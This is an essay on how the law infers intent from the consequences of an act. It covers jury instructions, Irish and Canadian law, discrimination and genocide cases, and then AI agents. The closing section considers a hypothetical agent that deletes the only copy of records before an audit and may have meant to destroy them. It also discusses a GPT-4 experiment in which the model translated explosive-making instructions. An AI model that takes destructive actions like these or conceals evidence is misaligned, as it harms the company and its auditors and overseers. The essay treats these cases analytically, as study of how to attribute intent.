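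The Sixth Circuit's *Defining the Crime and Related Matters*, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, has a milder version. The judge first tells jurors that nobody can read another person's mind, but that they can work out the defendant's state of mind from what he said and did and from the other circumstances. They may also consider the natural and probable results of what he knowingly did, and "whether it is reasonable to conclude that the defendant intended those results". The judge ends by telling them that "this, of course, is all for you to decide."

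An older handbook instruction, which the Sixth Circuit approved in 1979, was more suggestive. Judges using it told jurors that they "may consider it reasonable to draw the inference" that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. The trial judge in *United States v. Bohlmann*, a methamphetamine laboratory case that reached the appeals court in 1980, said that "as a general rule, it is reasonable to infer" such intent. None of these wordings requires jurors to find intent, but the *Bohlmann* judge told jurors that the inference was generally reasonable, while under the current Sixth Circuit instruction they decide that for themselves.

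Some judges have doubted whether juries should hear about the inference at all. In *United States v. Gaines* (1979), the Sixth Circuit recommended wording for trial judges to use if they "charge at all on inferred intent". The committee noted this doubt but decided that jurors needed "some guidance", particularly where the parties disputed intent. In *State v. Rainey* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court went further and suggested that judges should not instruct criminal juries on inferences, though it did not have to decide the point.

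An inference can also be unfair because of the fact it is based on. In *United States v. Waller* (2011), the trial judge told jurors that they could infer intent from, among other things, statements the defendant "made or omitted". The Third Circuit reversed the conviction because this invited jurors to use his silence after police had arrested him and told him of his right to remain silent. The instruction was improper even though it said only that jurors "may" draw the inference. The right to remain silent is much weaker if jurors can count silence as evidence of guilt.

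### Does "may infer" still put pressure on jurors?

Jurors may hear dozens of facts from witnesses and lawyers, but the judge singles out one and tells them it can prove intent. In a passage from *Morissette* that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Sandstrom*, Justice Jackson warned that even a presumption jurors are free to reject would "prejudge a conclusion which the jury should reach of its own volition". It could also give the fact an "artificial and fictional effect". Jurors are likely to take a judge's remarks about evidence more seriously than a prosecutor's, and may assume the judge mentioned this inference because it fits the case.

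Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, objected to the purpose of these inferences. Legislators create them to help prosecutors prove an element of a crime from another fact that commonly accompanies it. In Nesson's view, the inferences can help only by undermining the features of a criminal trial that do most to make the public respect verdicts. For example, if a statute about guns in cars makes a difference, it presumably does so in cases where jurors would otherwise have hesitated to convict.

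The main reply, from the Sixth Circuit committee, is that jurors need guidance. Jurors who hear that the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt may think this requires a confession or a witness who heard the defendant announce a plan. Unless they are told that the law allows them to infer intent from the circumstances, they could acquit people who are plainly guilty.

This is a good reason to tell jurors that circumstantial evidence can prove intent, but it does not explain why the judge should single out natural and probable consequences. The Sixth Circuit's instruction already covers everything the defendant said and did, and the prosecutor can argue in closing that the death was the obvious result. A judge who mentions that result could at least add that people sometimes fail to foresee likely results, or foresee them without trying to cause them.

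The Sixth Circuit committee gives such a warning in a nearby instruction, for defendants who may have deliberately ignored the obvious. Jurors may find that such a defendant knew a fact, but only if they are sure that he was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately closed his eyes to it. The judge also tells them that carelessness, negligence or foolishness "is not the same as knowledge". A similar sentence in the instruction on intent would make the prosecution's job only slightly harder.

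### Experiments on the wording

There is little experimental evidence on how jurors respond to these wordings. The most direct comes from *Presumption Instructions and Juror Decision Making* (Schmolesky, 1988), in which 264 undergraduates read a summary of a criminal case and answered questions about it. The defendant's apparent culpability varied across four levels, and each student received one of six presumption instructions, including conclusive, mandatory and permissive types.

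Only the conclusive presumption significantly increased the overall number of guilty verdicts. Students were more inclined to disregard the instructions when the defendant seemed less culpable. They made the most mistakes with the mandatory instruction meant to shift only the burden of production, returning guilty verdicts that were inconsistent with it. This result supports the Court's doubt in *Sandstrom* that jurors would understand a presumption in that limited way.

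The experiment is less informative about permissive inferences, and its result is weak evidence that "may infer" is harmless. If the groups were equal in size, 44 students received each instruction, so the experiment could easily have missed even a ten-point increase in the conviction rate. The students also read a summary on paper, while real jurors sit through a trial and hear the instruction from a judge.

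Other experiments suggest that a judge's wording can matter. In *Truth or Doubt?* (Cicchini and White, 2016), 300 mock jurors read the same case but received different instructions on the burden of proof. Of those told merely to search for the truth, 29.6% convicted, compared with 16% of those properly instructed on reasonable doubt, a figure given in Cicchini and White's *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*. *Jurors’ Presumption of Innocence* found that people thought a suspect more likely to be guilty once prosecutors had charged him, and that a judge's instruction to presume innocence reduced their belief in his guilt. Neither experiment tested an instruction about inferring intent, but if a judge can lower jurors' belief in guilt by telling them what to presume, a judge could plausibly raise it by telling them what they may infer.

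Clearer drafting can help jurors who misunderstand an instruction. *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* found that people understood rewritten instructions better than standard ones. But a juror who understands that the inference is optional may still draw it because the judge seems to think it sensible.

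## Where the presumption survives, and where purpose must be shown instead

Irish judges still tell murder juries that the law presumes intent. Under section 4(2) of the *Criminal Justice Act, 1964*, the accused "shall be presumed to have intended the natural and probable consequences of his conduct", although the presumption "may be rebutted". Jurors at Raymond Franklin's murder trial in Georgia heard nearly the same words, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that his conviction could not stand.

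### Ireland's rebuttable presumption

Ireland enacted the section in response to *Smith*. Its wording came from an amendment moved on 29 January 1964 in Dáil Éireann, the lower house of the Irish parliament, during the debate on the *Criminal Justice Bill, 1963* (1964). Section 4(1) requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury, so an ordinary person's foresight is no longer enough for murder. But the Irish parliament kept the presumption as a way of proving that intention. The English Law Commission rejected even a rebuttable presumption, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2001) noted in a consultation paper on murder, and section 8 of the British Act of 1967 contains no such presumption.

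The words "may be rebutted" leave open who must prove what. The Irish commission read section 4(2) as a rule about how to prove intention, and thought that the jury still had to decide what the accused actually intended. The Court of Criminal Appeal had taken a similar view in *People (DPP) v Hull* (1996), holding that the prosecution must satisfy the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the presumption has not been rebutted. A later judgment, which the law-reporting service Decisis summarises in *onus of proof of diminished responsibility did not undermine presumption of innocence*, likewise requires the prosecution to prove every element of murder.

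On this reading, the section at most shifts the burden of production, so it matters mainly when the accused offers no explanation and nothing else in the evidence suggests one. In such a case, English jurors could still be unsure whether the accused intended the consequences, whereas Irish jurors might think the law required them to find intent.

Brennan's worry in *Franklin*, that jurors would expect the defendant to rebut the presumption, applies here too. An Irish judge therefore needs to explain the burden of proof as well as read out the section.

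It is also unclear what Irish jurors are presuming. In *People v Murray*, which concerned the shooting of an off-duty policeman after a bank robbery, Mr Justice Walsh said that a person who intends a result must have foreseen it and "also willed" it. That comes close to requiring direct intention. If he was right, the presumption lets jurors conclude from the probability of death that the accused wished to cause it.

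The Court of Criminal Appeal was more cautious in *People v Douglas & Hayes*, where the charge was shooting with intent to murder. It treated a reasonable man's foresight of death as evidence of intent, but said the court must still decide whether the evidence proved "an actual intention to cause death". The Law Reform Commission took this as the Irish position on foresight generally, although section 4 applies only to murder and the remarks were not strictly a ruling on murder.

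It is also unsettled how probable a "probable" consequence must be. In the Irish Court of Appeal's *Director of Public Prosecutions -v- O'Loughlin* (2018), the appellant complained that the trial judge had not told the jury that section 4(2) requires virtual certainty or something very near it. That reading would bring Irish law close to *Woollin*, but such a strict test is hard to derive from the word "probable". In *People (Attorney General) v Hoey*, an earlier court declined to say whether judges may look beyond the words of the subsection.

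The subsection appears to have survived without amendment, and lawyers in *O'Loughlin* were still arguing over its original terms more than fifty years after its enactment. In 2001 the Law Reform Commission provisionally proposed extending murder to include reckless killings that show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", a phrase from the *Model Penal Code*. Prosecutors would then need the presumption less, because in the worst cases they could prove that the killer knew of the risk rather than what he intended.

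### Canada's common sense inference

In Canada, a judge tells jurors that a sane and sober person usually intends the predictable consequences of his acts, and that they may, but need not, infer intent on that basis. Canadian lawyers call this the "common sense inference". It can support either form of the intent for murder that prosecutors most often rely on: meaning to kill, or meaning to cause an injury that the killer knows is likely to be fatal and going ahead regardless of whether the victim dies.

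The words "sane and sober" limit the inference to people about whom the generalisation is reliable. If the tenant had drunk a bottle of whisky before she pushed the pot, knowing what sober tenants usually foresee would be little use. Jurors would first have to consider how much the whisky had affected her.

The Supreme Court of Canada addressed how judges should use the common sense inference in *R v Walle* (2012). Walle had shot a man in the chest at close range with a sawn-off rifle, and a judge sitting without a jury convicted him of second-degree murder. He argued on appeal that the judge had relied on the inference without properly considering evidence of his mental disorders.

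Justice Moldaver, writing for the whole court, gave guidance for jury trials. If there is evidence of intoxication or mental disorder that could realistically bear on the accused's state of mind, the judge must point it out and tell jurors to consider it, with all the other evidence, before they draw the inference. The judge must also tell jurors they do not have to draw it, particularly if that evidence leaves them with a reasonable doubt about intent. If there is no such evidence, the standard instruction is enough.

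Jurors who infer intent from an act's natural consequences before they consider the accused's drunkenness may treat the drunkenness as an excuse that the defence must prove. Victorian judges often directed juries in that way. They also used another test, whether drink had left the accused incapable of forming an intent, which the Supreme Court of Canada abandoned in *R v Robinson* (1996).

In *Walle*, the court thought the evidence of Walle's disorders had little bearing on whether he understood what a shot to the chest would do, and it dismissed his appeal. A person can have a serious disorder and still know that shooting someone can kill them. The Irish judgment on diminished responsibility rests on a similar point, since the judge said that evidence of a mental disorder does not "in itself" rebut the statutory presumption. The disorder may make a killer less blameworthy without affecting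 his foresight. Irish jurors must still ask whether it did affect his foresight, though section 4(2) contains no reminder to do so.

### Employers who favour union members

Outside the criminal law, American courts have sometimes applied the presumption openly. Federal labour law forbids an employer to discriminate between workers "to encourage or discourage membership in any labor organization", which seems to describe a purpose. In *Radio Officers' Union v. NLRB* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, to infer the necessary intent from the effects of an employer's actions.

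In one of the three disputes in the case, the newspaper distributor Gaynor News had made retroactive wage and holiday payments to its union workers but not to non-union workers doing the same job. Direct evidence that Gaynor meant to encourage union membership was unnecessary, because workers who see that members get extra money have an obvious reason to join or stay in. The Court relied on the common-law rule that "a man is held to intend the foreseeable consequences of his conduct", and said that an employer's denials were no defense where encouraging membership was a natural consequence of the payments.

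This rule is stronger than a permissive inference. An employer who sincerely wants only to keep the peace with a powerful union can still lose, because the Court treated the foreseeable effect of his conduct on union membership as sufficient. But the rule applied only to conduct that by its nature encourages or discourages membership. In *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967), where a company had withheld holiday pay from strikers, the Court distinguished such conduct from discrimination that does only slight harm to workers' rights. If the harm is slight and the employer shows a legitimate and substantial business reason, the board needs evidence of an anti-union motive.

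### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts and took several examinations for better jobs. In 1971 she came second in one but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. State law gave veterans a lifelong preference that placed every qualified veteran ahead of all other candidates. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had long limited how many women they accepted.

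Feeney argued that the law discriminated against women in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. Relying on the presumption, she argued that the legislators must have known an absolute preference for veterans would keep women out of the best civil service jobs, and so must have intended it. A lower federal court had ruled in her favour, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979).

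Justice Stewart accepted that the legislature had foreseen the effect on women, but he held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislature must have chosen its policy at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. One way to apply the test is to imagine that half the veterans had been women. If Massachusetts would still have passed the same law, the harm to women was a side effect. Stewart found nothing to suggest that the state had adopted or kept the preference to hold women back.

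In a footnote, he said that such an inevitable effect could support a strong inference of purpose, but that an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Here the state had a familiar and legitimate reason for rewarding veterans, which explained the effect on women just as well as hostility would.

Justice Marshall, joined by Brennan, thought that such a lopsided and foreseeable effect should require the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice. He pointed out that other states helped veterans in milder ways, such as adding points to their marks. That is reasonable evidence, because a legislature that picks the most harmful of several ways to reach its goal may have had another aim. It is not conclusive, because an absolute preference also helps veterans more than a few extra points do.

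Thirteen days later Brennan wrote the opinion in *Sandstrom*, which forbade judges to put a burden of this kind on criminal defendants. The two positions are consistent because Massachusetts did not face prison and knew far more than Feeney did about why it had passed the law.

The choice of test would have changed the result in both disputes. Feeney would have had a very good case under the rule in *Radio Officers*, because Massachusetts knew exactly how its law would affect women. Under the rule in *Feeney*, an employer like Gaynor could answer that it made the payments because the union demanded them, and that it did not care whether anyone joined as a result. The board would then have to prove that the employer wanted the union to gain members.

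The main argument for the stricter test is that almost every law has predictable and unequal effects. A sales tax falls more heavily on poor families, and its supporters know this. If foresight were enough, courts would have to treat much ordinary legislation as deliberate discrimination. The drawback is that a legislature can knowingly impose severe harm on a group as long as it does so in pursuit of another goal. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the same test to Georgia's death penalty. A Black prisoner presented statistics suggesting that race affected who was sentenced to death, but he could not show that the legislature had kept the penalty because of that effect.

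### Inferring an intent to destroy a group

The purpose requirement is even stricter for genocide. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the killer has an "intent to destroy" the group, in whole or in part. States rarely announce this intent, so the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, usually has to infer it from what their forces did.

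The International Court of Justice will infer genocidal intent from what a state's forces did only if the evidence leaves no other reasonable explanation, a standard that resembles proof beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence that fits mass expulsion as well as it fits destruction is not enough, however terrible the events were. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, notes that only the evidence about the massacre at Srebrenica met this standard in the case over Bosnia, and that no evidence met it in the later case between Croatia and Serbia.

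On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time, by nine votes to six. The case concerned Myanmar's military operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in northern Rakhine State. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), about 815,000 Rohingya lived there before the operations of 2017. The court considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

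Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents, who had attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017. The judges also considered whether the army had wanted to punish the Rohingya or drive them out. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the majority found that none of these aims reasonably accounted for the evidence as a whole. Judge Iwasawa, the court's president, said the atrocities "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population" (quoted in Regan's CNN report, *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*).

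The court gave particular weight to sexual violence, extreme violence against children and attacks on people who were already fleeing. Attacks on fleeing people are especially useful for distinguishing expulsion from destruction, because an army that only wants people to leave has little reason to shoot them on the way out. It might do so to spread terror and discourage them from returning, so these attacks don't prove a purpose of destruction by themselves, but they are less consistent with expulsion than burning houses is.

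The majority also made clear that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. As Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the only intent. A military aim defeats the inference if it explains all the evidence, because it is then a reasonable alternative. If it explains only the attacks on armed insurgents, it leaves the killing of children unexplained. Similarly, under *Feeney*, a legislature has a discriminatory purpose if it acts even partly because of the harm.

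The six dissenters thought the majority had failed to rule out reasonable alternatives and relied too heavily on context, such as hate speech and years of discrimination. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), agrees that the court kept its strict test but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He nevertheless considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, complain that genocide has become hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

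This criticism is strongest for the evidence of context. A government that means to expel a minority will also discriminate against it and spread hatred of it, so those facts do little to show whether the government meant to expel the group or destroy it. They can still count against the claim that the army was only hunting insurgents. The finding of genocide therefore depends heavily on the manner of the killings, which gave the majority a better case than the number of dead alone would have.

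Akin reports that the court also allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" on matters that Myanmar had kept hidden by refusing to cooperate, without requiring Myanmar to disprove genocide. This is fair when a state controls the evidence, provided that judges do not treat missing evidence itself as proof of an intent to destroy.

### Wrongs of harm and wrongs of purpose

The Myanmar judgment applied two standards of intent to the same deaths. Aceris Law explains that the court treated a killing as intentional if the perpetrator either meant to cause death or knew that death was a likely consequence. Soldiers who set fire to a house knowing that the family inside would probably die could meet that standard even if they only wanted to clear the land. But the court separately required an intent to destroy the Rohingya as a group, which the soldiers' knowledge would not establish.

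The other cases divide in a similar way. Murder is wrong chiefly because of the harm it does, and a person who knows that his act will kill has done most of what the law condemns, whatever else he wanted. Courts can therefore rely heavily on foresight to establish intent, and the remaining disputes in Ireland and Canada are about whether the accused had that foresight. Genocide and discrimination under *Feeney* are wrongs defined by purpose. A claim can fail even when everyone agrees that the state foresaw the effect, because the state had a different aim.

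*Radio Officers* doesn't fit the division neatly, because the labour statute describes a purpose but the Court accepted a foreseeable effect as proof of it. The most likely explanation is that the Court cared most about protecting workers from pressure over whether to join a union, which they feel whatever their employer intended. The proof courts require therefore depends on both how the wrong is worded and whether they mainly want to prevent the effect or condemn the reason for causing it.

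## What the inference would require of an AI system

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that can operate other software by itself, to cut its data-storage bill. The agent deletes a large old folder that held the only copy of some payment records, a week before an auditor was due to read them. Deleting a folder predictably deletes what is in it, so the loss of the records was a natural and probable consequence. If a bookkeeper had deleted the folder, the auditor would have good reason to be suspicious.

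The auditor suspects the bookkeeper because people generally foresee the obvious results of their acts and avoid results they do not want. Neither generalisation is safe to assume about the agent. An investigator has to ask whether the agent represented the loss of the records when it acted, and whether it chose to delete the folder because doing so would destroy them.

### Did the system represent the result?

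Foresight in a person is a kind of awareness, and nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system is aware of anything. But an investigator can ask whether the agent had information that the records would be lost, and whether it used that information to decide what to do.

A bookkeeper who can explain why a company must keep its payment records will probably hesitate before deleting them. An AI agent's general knowledge is weaker evidence of what it considered. Many agents run on language models trained on far more text than anyone could read, so an agent may be able to recite the rules on financial records without having checked whether a folder it deleted contained such records. If an investigator later asks it what happens when somebody deletes the only copy of a file, a correct answer shows only that the agent could have worked out the result.

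The agent may also have had information that a person would have lacked. It could have read ten thousand files in the minute before it deleted them, while the bookkeeper would have seen only the folder's name. An ordinary person's foresight can therefore be too high or too low a standard for the agent.

The agent's activity log is better evidence. If the agent opened the payment records before deleting them, it probably had the relevant information. If it also wrote a note that no other copy existed, the evidence that it foresaw the consequences is much stronger, although a system's written reasoning may not describe what produced its choice.

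An investigator can blame somebody for a result without claiming that they foresaw it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) measures blame partly by how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome. That probability need not be the one the person had in mind. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning about heart patients, an investigator can use the probability he would have assigned if he had read it. This objective test applies only to blame. The paper defines intention separately, in terms of the agent's beliefs and preferences, and so avoids the confusion in *Smith*.

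### Did the system choose the action because of the result?

People care about many things without being told to. Even a bookkeeper with no interest in audits would rather not lose her job, so if she knowingly deletes the records, she probably has a reason. An AI agent may have no preference about the records.

Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn high scores more likely. Suppose developers scored the agent on how much space it freed in practice tasks that never included an important file. Its training then gave it no reason to either spare or destroy the payment records. The deletion is then good evidence that the practice tasks were badly designed, but poor evidence that the agent was trying to obstruct an audit.

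Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose, so the investigator cannot assume that the agent was pursuing the goal the company gave it. The investigator needs a way to tell a goal from a side effect without relying on human motives.

### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to a person or a program. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would lose its reason for acting once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same result. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

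The full definition uses three technical terms. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A setting is one way in which the circumstances outside the agent's control might turn out. Utility is a number for how good an overall result is for the agent, and expected utility is its average over the possible settings, weighted by how probable they are. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in a setting e if it meets these conditions:

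1. O is part or all of a set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y has its own group of settings, and for the outcomes in O this group includes e.
2. Some alternative policy π′ would be at least as good for the agent as π if the outcomes in Y, in their groups of settings, were sure to turn out as they would under π.
3. Condition 2 would fail if one removed anything from Y or from the groups of settings.

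Condition 2 can be written as:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as under π

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gains 10 units of utility from freeing storage space, gains nothing from the loss of the records, and loses 1 unit by carrying out the deletion. Its only alternative is to do nothing.

| What is guaranteed to happen anyway | Utility of deleting | Utility of doing nothing |
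|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The records disappear | 9 | 0 |
| The space becomes free | 9 | 10 |

If the records were going to disappear anyway, the agent would still do better by deleting the folder, so it did not delete the folder to destroy them. If the space was going to become free anyway, the agent would do better by doing nothing, so it intended to free the space. Guaranteeing both results would also make doing nothing better, but condition 3 excludes the records because guaranteeing the free space is enough by itself, so their loss is a side effect.

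If the agent instead gained 10 from the loss of the records and nothing from the space, the answers would be reversed, even though it would delete the same folder. If it gained 6 from each result, deletion would be worth 11 after the cost. Guaranteeing only one result would make doing nothing worth 6, so the agent would still delete the folder. Guaranteeing both would make doing nothing worth 12, so it would not. The agent therefore intended both results, and this is why the definition allows Y to be larger than O.

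The settings matter when a result sometimes happens regardless of what the system does. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and gains utility whenever the user watches. When the user falls asleep with the app running, the program does not intentionally cause the viewing, because the video would have kept playing no matter what the program recommended.

The definition also requires foresight, because it relies on the agent's own model of the world. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him that way. Similarly, an agent whose model did not connect the folder with the payment records cannot have intended to destroy the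 records by deleting the folder.

Only direct intention meets this definition. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By their definition he did not intend to destroy the car, though an English court could find that he had oblique intention. A legislature that wanted to cover oblique intention in AI systems would have to ask instead whether the result was virtually certain according to the system's model.

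### Rerunning the system with one fact changed

Investigators rarely know an AI system's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of the definition that relies on behaviour. The investigator guarantees the suspected goal in advance and checks whether the system still acts the same way.

Repeating a decision under changed conditions is far easier with software than with people. Nobody can put the tenant back on her balcony with the same thoughts and an empty street below. But engineers can often restore an agent to an earlier state and run it a thousand times, with plenty of free space in some runs and the records already gone in others. If it leaves the folder alone only when there is free space, that is good evidence that it deletes folders to free space rather than to destroy the records.

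The paper tries the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural test, this change means that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to call for help.

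Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make C-4, because it stopped helping once he was guaranteed to have that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case GPT-4 resembles Louis and the pedestrian. Or, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be both helpful and harmless, the name may have changed how it weighed the two. Either way, the user's extra sentence changed more than the one fact it was supposed to change.

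People are also sensitive to wording, but a language model receives the whole situation as text, so investigators can hardly change a fact without changing the words. They can partly correct for this by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 but doesn't claim any knowledge of how to make it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the name probably explains the refusal.

The two versions of the definition have been proved to agree only for an ideal agent, one that chooses the best policy however its circumstances change and prefers its policy to an alternative only when its policy is strictly better. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but admit that it is unclear how closely language models fit this description. If the agent in the storage example is a poor planner, its behaviour may be much weaker evidence of its goal.

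### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour never determines an agent's goal without an assumption about how well the agent plans. The paper is about how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the basic proof applies to any agent.

They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The reward function represents the goal. The planner represents the agent's competence, including any mistakes it tends to make. Suppose the storage agent deletes the folder whenever the disk is full. At least three combinations fit:

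| Score for deleting | Score for keeping | How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Deletes |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Deletes |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and follows a fixed rule | Deletes |

The agent in the top row has the goal of deleting the folder and pursues it competently. The agent in the middle row has the goal of keeping the folder but gets every decision wrong. The agent in the bottom row has no goal. All three behave identically, so an observer can't tell from an agent's behavior which of the three it is.

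More observation does not solve the problem. Suppose reruns show that the agent does not delete the folder when there is plenty of space. The investigator can keep all three explanations by changing the scores and the fixed rule to match the new behaviour. This is possible even if the investigator knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out a perfectly incompetent agent, however absurd such an agent sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination. Any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Given that information, each of the three in the table takes only a few more lines of code to describe, so they are all about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the scores and the planner also adds very little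 to the length.

A more sensible explanation is likely to be longer, because it has to describe which mistakes the agent makes and when. It might be that the agent aims to cut the bill and plans reasonably well, but forgets to look for other copies when working through a long list. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is likely to be longer, but they do not prove this part of their conclusion, and their evidence is about human irrationality. A simple AI system may have a simple sensible explanation, but even then the investigator could not use simplicity to choose between that explanation and its reverse.

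An assumption about which goals are likely or how agents plan makes an answer possible again. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. A common one is that an agent usually chooses the better action and makes random mistakes. This excludes the agent that always chooses the worst action, but it can mislead when mistakes follow a pattern. If the storage agent never checks for copies, an investigator who expects only random mistakes may conclude that it is trying to destroy records.

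The presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts rests on the assumption that the defendant notices obvious results and acts to get what he wants. The Canadian wording limits the inference to people who are sane and sober, since the assumption is not true of everyone. Jurors can make it about other adults because they have spent their lives among them, but they have no comparable experience of a new AI system.

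Engineers may also have evidence from how the developers trained the agent, and they can sometimes alter parts of the program to see what the agent's choices depend on. If changing its internal estimate of free space changes what it deletes, the fixed rule in the last row becomes much less plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour alone, so such evidence can be useful, although engineers still have to decide which part of the program counts as a goal.

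### A proposal to presume intent in AI programs

Courts may need to decide who pays for the lost records long before anyone can say what the agent was trying to do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a legal presumption that AI programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of what they do.

They think current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by using a program for work a person used to do. To prevent this, they would both attribute intentions to programs and hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards. Where a human actor would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, those who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to act reasonably. Where the law already demands the highest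 care, as it does of someone managing a client's money, the same duty would apply if a program did the work.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption resembles the one in *Smith*, but they describe it as treating an actor as if it had an intention, whatever its real one, and do not claim that it reveals what anyone was thinking. Since they believe that the programs have no intentions, it would make little sense to let evidence of a program's intentions rebut the presumption, so it is effectively conclusive. Nobody would convict the program, though, because in their view humans are always the responsible parties.

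Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that subjective tests exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats understood that the messages could frighten people, partly because a stricter law might deter innocent speakers. A program has no political liberty and cannot become afraid to speak, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

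That argument is convincing about the program, but it is people who pay or go to prison. Fear of liability can deter a developer from releasing useful software, just as it can deter a speaker from saying something true. The proposal is therefore easier to defend when the penalty is compensation than when it is punishment. If intent to destroy evidence is an element of the crime, *Sandstrom* also bars an American prosecutor from using the presumption to prove that a manager had that intent. A legislature would instead have to create an offence based on carelessness.

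Ayres and Balkin cite a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, as authority for the presumption, but the comment is narrower than their proposal. It concerns a person who knows that a result is certain or substantially certain and acts anyway. That is oblique intention, which requires actual foresight. Their proposal requires only that the result be foreseeable, so it would cover many side effects that the program did not represent.

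They also make little use of the presumption in their own examples. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care, as with a defective product. On copyright, they write that one cannot argue that language models "willfully infringed", because the models lack intentions. If the law presumed that programs intend foreseeable results, one could argue that a model willfully infringed whenever the copying was foreseeable. They seem to rely almost entirely on their second strategy, which is to require reasonable care from the humans.

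*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a more selective approach. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and draws on experiments about whether agents persist in pursuing goals. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates whether an AI system is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could therefore call the deletion intentional without giving the agent rights. Applying the factors would take more work than a general presumption, but it leaves room for evidence that a result was only a side effect.

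In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. This could prevent some harm instead of compensating for it afterwards, but the problem of intent remains. Many laws forbid an act only when somebody does it for a certain purpose, so the designers would need to decide what counts as a purpose in a program.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons, which have included Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. AI agents, she argues, sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. If she is right, a court could use Ayres and Balkin's presumption to treat an AI agent as having intended a loss and still find nobody to pay for it.

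Even when there is somebody to pay for a loss, engineers cannot use the presumption to work out how to prevent the next one. If the agent deleted the folder to free space, the company can buy more storage, and the agent will probably leave other records alone. If it deleted the folder to destroy the records, more storage will make no difference, and it may look for the backups. A court can order the same compensation in both cases, but an engineer who assumes the court has discovered the agent's actual goal may fix the wrong problem.

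### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

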